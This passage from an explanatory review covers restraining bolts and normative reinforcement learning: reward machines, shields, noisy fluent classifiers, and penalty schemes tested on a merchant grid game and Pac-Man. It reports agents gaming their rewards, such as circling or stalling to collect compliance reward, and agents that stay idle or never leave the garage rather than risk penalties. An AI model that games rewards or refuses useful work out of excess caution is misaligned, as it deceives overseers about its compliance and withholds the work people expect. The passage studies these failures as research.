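They also tested a reward machine that ended a run at the first violation. It succeeded in less than 4% of runs on the forbidden-region task, but this is poor evidence about safety because two of the three robots almost never completed the tasks without a forbidden region either. Rewards that depend on a whole formula are rare, so an agent may never come across one by chance. Manganaris et al. and Olivieri et al. both address this with hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as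 a success at whatever goal the agent did reach.

Reward-based methods do well when no other reward competes with the rule. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a logic that can express measured quantities and deadlines. It shows that any policy that earns the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. On five simulated control tasks, the agents came close to full compliance within 400,000 steps. These tests left out the environments' own rewards, so the T terms in the inequality were zero.

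Yüksel and colleagues instead keep the task reward and correct the agent's action at every step. In one of their simulations, a vehicle had to visit a moving charging station at regular intervals while it learned another task. It met this requirement in 99.56% of training episodes, and in 95.2% in a harder case with two more moving targets. Most of the failures were late arrivals. The vehicle earned less task reward than an unconstrained one. The method also assumes very simple motion and a known limit on disturbances.

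*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same difference in a small grid world with lava. Agents with a shield broke the safety rule only a few times, while the agent without one reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

### Mistaken sensors

All of this assumes that the sensors detect the fluents correctly. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption and use an image classifier to estimate the probability of each fluent. Their noisy bolt treats a fluent as true if its probability is at least 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the automaton still advances, but the agent receives a fixed penalty, usually smaller than the final reward. This gives the agent a reason to comply in ways that the classifier can detect with high confidence.

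Verma and colleagues report that their agents followed all four rules they tried on a six-by-six grid, which they judged by watching the agents. One rule required the agent to pass through exactly one of two corners on its way to the goal. The classifier for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, and the agent learned to go through the other corner. In Breakout, an agent given a rule about clearing the left side failed to learn the game.

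The thresholds work better for goals than for prohibitions. Suppose the classifier gives a 45% chance that a guest is a minor. The bolt then treats the guest as an adult, and the robot can serve them beer without incurring even the penalty for low confidence. The robot also avoids that penalty when the classifier is confident but wrong.

Probabilistic logic shields, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes and extends, multiply the agent's chance of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the robot was equally likely to serve the beer or to wait, and waiting is certainly safe, the chance of serving falls from 50% to about 35%. This accounts for the doubt about whether serving is safe, but the robot may still serve the beer.

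### What a formal guarantee would need

Guaranteed safe AI is a research programme that requires three components: a specification of acceptable behaviour, a world model that predicts the effects of actions, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. A restraining bolt supplies the specification, in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Its automata can also monitor whether a finished run complied, but this does not prove that the next run will. The bolt has no world model, because its inventors wanted designers to be able to do without one. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, formally checking whether a learned policy obeys the bolt would first require modelling how actions change the fluents and linking the agent's features to them. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, could then serve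 as the verifier. The simulator used in training is not enough for such a proof, because it produces only samples of what might happen.

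## From rewarding compliance to punishing violations of norms

De Giacomo and colleagues built the restraining bolt for rules that a run either satisfies or fails. Since 2024, a group at TU Wien has adapted it to norms, meaning the obligations, prohibitions and permissions of law, ethics and social custom.

### How norms differ from other rules

A norm describes what ought to happen, and it stays in force even when somebody breaks it. Most norms apply only under some condition, and many have exceptions. Some, called contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only when another obligation has been broken. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account by two of the researchers, gives an example from driving. A car should keep ten metres from the vehicles in front of it and behind it. If the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room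 in front.

Temporal logic is poorly suited to all this. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proves that no formula of linear temporal logic can mean "p is obligatory". Suppose such a formula were true of exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every run would comply with it and make the negation true. A run that complied with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is a contradiction.

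A designer can still write a formula that picks out the compliant runs without stating the obligation itself. For "p is obligatory when q", that formula is □(q → p). But this approach also fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. The standard example is the "gentle murder": you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. If the formula is true only of runs that obey every norm, nobody kills in those runs and the second norm is redundant. If it is also true of runs that break the first norm and obey the second, killing gently is as good as not killing, and the first norm is redundant.

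Neufeld and colleagues show the effect in their own grid game. A merchant gathers wood from trees and ore from rocks and sells them at a market across the map. Bandits attack in certain dangerous cells, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods, or try to escape, which always fails. The "pacifist" merchant ought to avoid dangerous cells and, if it enters one, to hand over its goods. It can't reach the market without crossing a dangerous area, so under the strict formula it can never leave the area around its home. Under the lenient formula, its best route also crosses a second dangerous area that it could have avoided.

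A restraining bolt avoids the choice because each norm can have its own formula and reward. Not killing then ranks highest, followed by killing gently and then killing brutally.

### Why rewarding compliance also rewards delay

A different problem with the bolt is that it can reward the agent when a conditional norm does not apply. In logic, "if pedestrians are at the crossing, the car stops" is true whenever there are no pedestrians. The automaton for □(q → p) therefore accepts at every step until q first becomes true, and a bolt that rewards every accepting step rewards the agent until then, whatever it does. In experiments for their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues saw agents run in circles to collect more of this reward.

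They illustrate the problem with a small version of the merchant game. The merchant starts in a dangerous cell and can pass a rock and a tree on its way to the market. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it delivers. The bolt's formula is □(tree → ¬extract), "never extract wood", and the bolt gives r at every step where the formula holds. The table gives the discounted values at γ = 0.9. Its third column follows the 2024 paper's way of counting, extended to a fourth policy that the paper leaves out. Its last column uses the formula's ordinary automaton.

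| Policy | Task reward | Bolt reward, 2024 count | Bolt reward, ordinary automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, take only ore, go to market | 75.4 | 6.51r | 6.51r |
| Fight, take ore and wood, go to market | 143.0 | 5.86r | 3.44r |
| Keep trying to escape until the game ends | −10.3 | 7.94r | 7.94r |
| Fail to escape 14 times, then fight and take only ore | 17.2 | 9.20r | 9.20r |

In the 2024 count, the merchant loses one reward by cutting the tree, the one due at that step. Prompt obedience then beats disobedience only if r is above 103.1, and beats endless escape attempts only if r is below 60.0. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that no reward makes prompt obedience better than both alternatives.

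The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that disobedience forfeits only one reward, which does not fit the formula. Once the merchant extracts wood, the automaton enters a sink state and the rewards stop permanently. Disobedience therefore forfeits six rewards, so r only has to exceed 22.0, and every value between 22.0 and 60.0 makes prompt obedience the best of the paper's three policies.

Their conclusion still holds, because the merchant has a better way to stall. As long as fighting still works after a failed escape, the merchant can stall first and obey afterwards. Each extra step delays the task reward but earns another reward from the bolt, which makes stalling worthwhile whenever r is above 21.6. So any bolt reward large enough to protect the tree also makes the merchant stall. This failure is milder than the one in the paper, because the merchant eventually reaches the market.

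A designer could instead use the fluent Done to give the reward once, at the end of the episode. In this example r then has to exceed about 175 if the reward comes on the last step before the market. r has no upper limit, because waiting only makes the reward later and smaller. The weakness of this scheme is that a merchant that has cut one tree has already lost the reward, so it loses nothing more by cutting the others. Giving a reward at every step with the ordinary automaton has the same weakness.

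### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their normative restraining bolt contains violation specifications, which are formulas that become true when the agent breaks a norm, and attaches a penalty to each. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. An agent that waits where no norm applies now receives nothing for waiting. In the small merchant game, any penalty above 103.1 for extracting wood works, with no upper limit.

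The specifications cover three kinds of obligation:

| Kind | When the agent breaks it | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: do α whenever β holds | β holds and α does not | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: after β, keep α true until the deadline δ | α fails before δ arrives | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement: after β, make α true before the deadline δ | δ arrives before α | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

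All three formulas begin with "eventually", so they stay true forever once they have become true. Without a correction, the bolt would punish the agent at every step after a single violation, whatever the agent did next. To prevent this, the automaton resets to its initial state after a violation of a punctual or achievement obligation. After a violation of a maintenance obligation, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation lasts until the deadline and the agent can violate it again.

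A second formula can express an exception to a norm by giving a positive reward that cancels the penalty. One bolt deducts 100 points when the merchant extracts wood and returns them if it had no wood yet, so the penalty takes effect only with the second tree. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant took wood once. In another test, with a penalty of 50 for not reaching the market before sunset, it chose a shorter and less profitable route.

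The pacifist merchant received a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. The researchers set the game to push the merchant towards the market, so it had to pass through the first dangerous area. It gave up its goods there and later went around the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, the merchant would already have been incurring the penalty when it reached the second area and would have had no reason to turn away.

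Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. If a penalty is too small, the agent accepts it and violates the norm anyway. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with prohibitions on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid with a forbidden centre. One planner accepted a violation if it brought the cube more than about 6.7 centimetres closer to its goal, and it reached the goal far more often than it obeyed the law. Another discarded every action it predicted would be illegal, and it obeyed in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as a planner with no law. The comparison shows the effect of a low penalty and is not evidence against a sufficiently high one.

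### Ranking the norms and computing the penalties

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replace trial and error with an algorithm. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #IJCAI2025 distinguished paper award winners* (2025) lists the work as one of three winners at IJCAI, a major AI conference. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several reward functions instead of one. Each norm becomes an objective of its own, with a reward of −1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. Let V(π) be the task reward that policy π expects to earn, and let Nᵢ(π) be its expected number of violations of norm i, both discounted. The agent then maximises

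V(π) − r₁N₁(π) − r₂N₂(π) − …

where rᵢ is the penalty for norm i.

If the norms never conflict, some policy is best on all the norm objectives at once. The first theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, is that any such policy minimises the discounted count of violations of every norm. Because of the discounting, the policy with the lowest count may violate a norm more often than another policy would, but later. At γ = 0.9, for example, two violations seven steps from now count for less than one violation today (2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96). Robohub's account, in which the agent will violate norms "as little as possible", omits this qualification.

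For norms that do conflict, the designer supplies a lexicographic ordering, in which no gain on a lower-ranked norm can make up for any loss on a higher-ranked one. Of all policies, the method keeps those with the lowest count for the top norm, then from these the ones with the lowest count for the next norm, and so on down the list. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists and that an agent with the right penalties learns it, provided that learning reaches an optimum. They compute the penalties in two stages before training starts:

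1. Convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of penalties. It works like ordinary value iteration, which improves estimates of state values until they settle, except that it carries along a whole set of value vectors for each state.
2. A linear program picks the smallest penalties that make the desired policy better than all the others on that list. It minimises r₁ + r₂ + … under the condition that the desired policy's total exceeds each rival's by at least a small margin.

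In the main test, the merchant's higher-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-ranked norm was to avoid danger. With only the danger norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, the algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing sunset and 57.5 for entering danger, and the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second. The higher-ranked norm has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already has an incentive to reach the market and a small penalty is enough to reinforce it, whereas the danger penalty has to outweigh the value of the resources on the more dangerous route.

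For the pacifist norms, the algorithm returned 2.9 and 67.7, each a little over half the value the researchers had chosen by hand (5 and 120).

Separate objectives also let a designer switch norms on and off. In one test the merchant was banned from extracting wood, but after 15 steps a permission to take one piece came into force. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and obeyed the ban after that. Switching may require solving the linear program again, but not repeating the computationally intensive first stage. However, the stored estimates for each norm describe what happens if the agent keeps behaving as it did under the old norms. After a lasting change, choosing actions from these estimates gives a policy no worse than the old one, but not necessarily the best for the new norms.

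The computation for two norms on this small grid took about two and a half hours on one processor core with up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies on the list grows exponentially with the number of states, and each added norm multiplies the number of states. Unlike the original bolt, the algorithm also requires a model of the world, because value iteration needs the transition probabilities.

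### Pac-Man and the car that never leaves the garage

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) moves to a game too large for tables of values. It uses two standard neural-network methods, deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The network receives 83 features of the game and the current state of every automaton.

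They also give up the strict ordering. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, while staying in the garage carries none, so under a lexicographic ordering the car never leaves. No number of completed trips can make up for even a tiny increase in risk.

Their replacement is a score for whole policies. It adds the policy's average game score, as a share of the maximum, to its compliance rate for each norm, with each rate multiplied by a power of b that rises with the norm's rank. At b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a top-ranked norm counts as much as ten points on the norm below it. Larger values of b bring the score closer to a strict ordering of the norms. In one test with two norms, raising b improved compliance with the higher norm only slightly and made compliance with the lower one much worse.

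A search program then looks for the penalties whose trained agents score best. It tries 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points and trains five agents for each combination. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single core, so a search that trains every agent for that long takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. The search is not guaranteed to find the best penalties. As a check, Neufeld and colleagues ran it on the merchant game, where it found different penalties from the exact algorithm, but they led to the same behaviour.

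In Pac-Man, the player clears a maze of food while two ghosts wander about. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids this. With a DQN agent, ghosts eaten per game fell from about 3.7 to 0.009, and the average score fell from 1,490 to 869. The norm itself accounts for most of the lost points, because eating four ghosts is worth 800 of the 1,795 points available, so an agent that eats none can score about 1,000 at most. The vegan agent also won 93% of its games, up from 84%.

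The "vegetarian" norms add a permission to eat the blue ghost. The DQN agent ate blue ghosts about as often as an unrestrained one did, but the PPO agent ate fewer than half as many as before. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

They compare their results with published figures for two rival methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which Tappler also co-wrote. Both methods use a logical model of the game to plan small corrections to an agent's choices.

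| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative bolt, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Normative bolt, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolt clearly does better on the vegan norm, but neither version beats OFTEN-DEEPRL on both measures for the vegetarian norms. The bolt's agents also trained on more experience, though they needed no model of the game.

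### Where the penalties fall short

The hardest test combines the vegan norm with a higher-ranked "hungry" norm, under which Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, so an ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. The PPO agent came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts. It won 82% of games and broke the hungry norm in under 4%. The DQN agent won only 18% of games and broke the hungry norm in 41%. These results understate what DQN could do, because the search had tuned the penalties for PPO. Oddly, DQN's wins rose to 77% with a third norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still for one turn after eating a ghost. DQN never broke this third norm.

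Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of the 83 features. These agents obeyed the vegan norm almost perfectly but broke the vegetarian one about twice as often as before, because edible ghosts turn very pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. With the hungry norm alone, the average agent won 65% of games. Training from images produced no agents that played well under the conflicting norms. The penalty for eating a ghost arrives at once, but the penalty for staying hungry arrives long after the choices that caused it, so the agent has difficulty learning that it can avoid the hunger penalty.

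Penalties can also bring back the waiting they were meant to remove. *NormGym* (2026) tests agents on unstated norms that they have to infer. Without penalties, one DQN agent completed its task in 100% of runs on a familiar layout, but it also obeyed the norm in only 6.7%. A penalty of 20 points per violation, along with a smaller one for collisions, cut task success to 10.7% and raised success with compliance only to 8.0%. The agent often just waited, which is safe when it can't tell what it will be punished for. An agent with a restraining bolt is better placed to tell, because it receives the state of each automaton.

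That advantage depends on a correct labelling function, which is provided in all the Pac-Man experiments, even those with images. Neufeld and colleagues expect that errors in a learned function could slow training and lead to worse policies.
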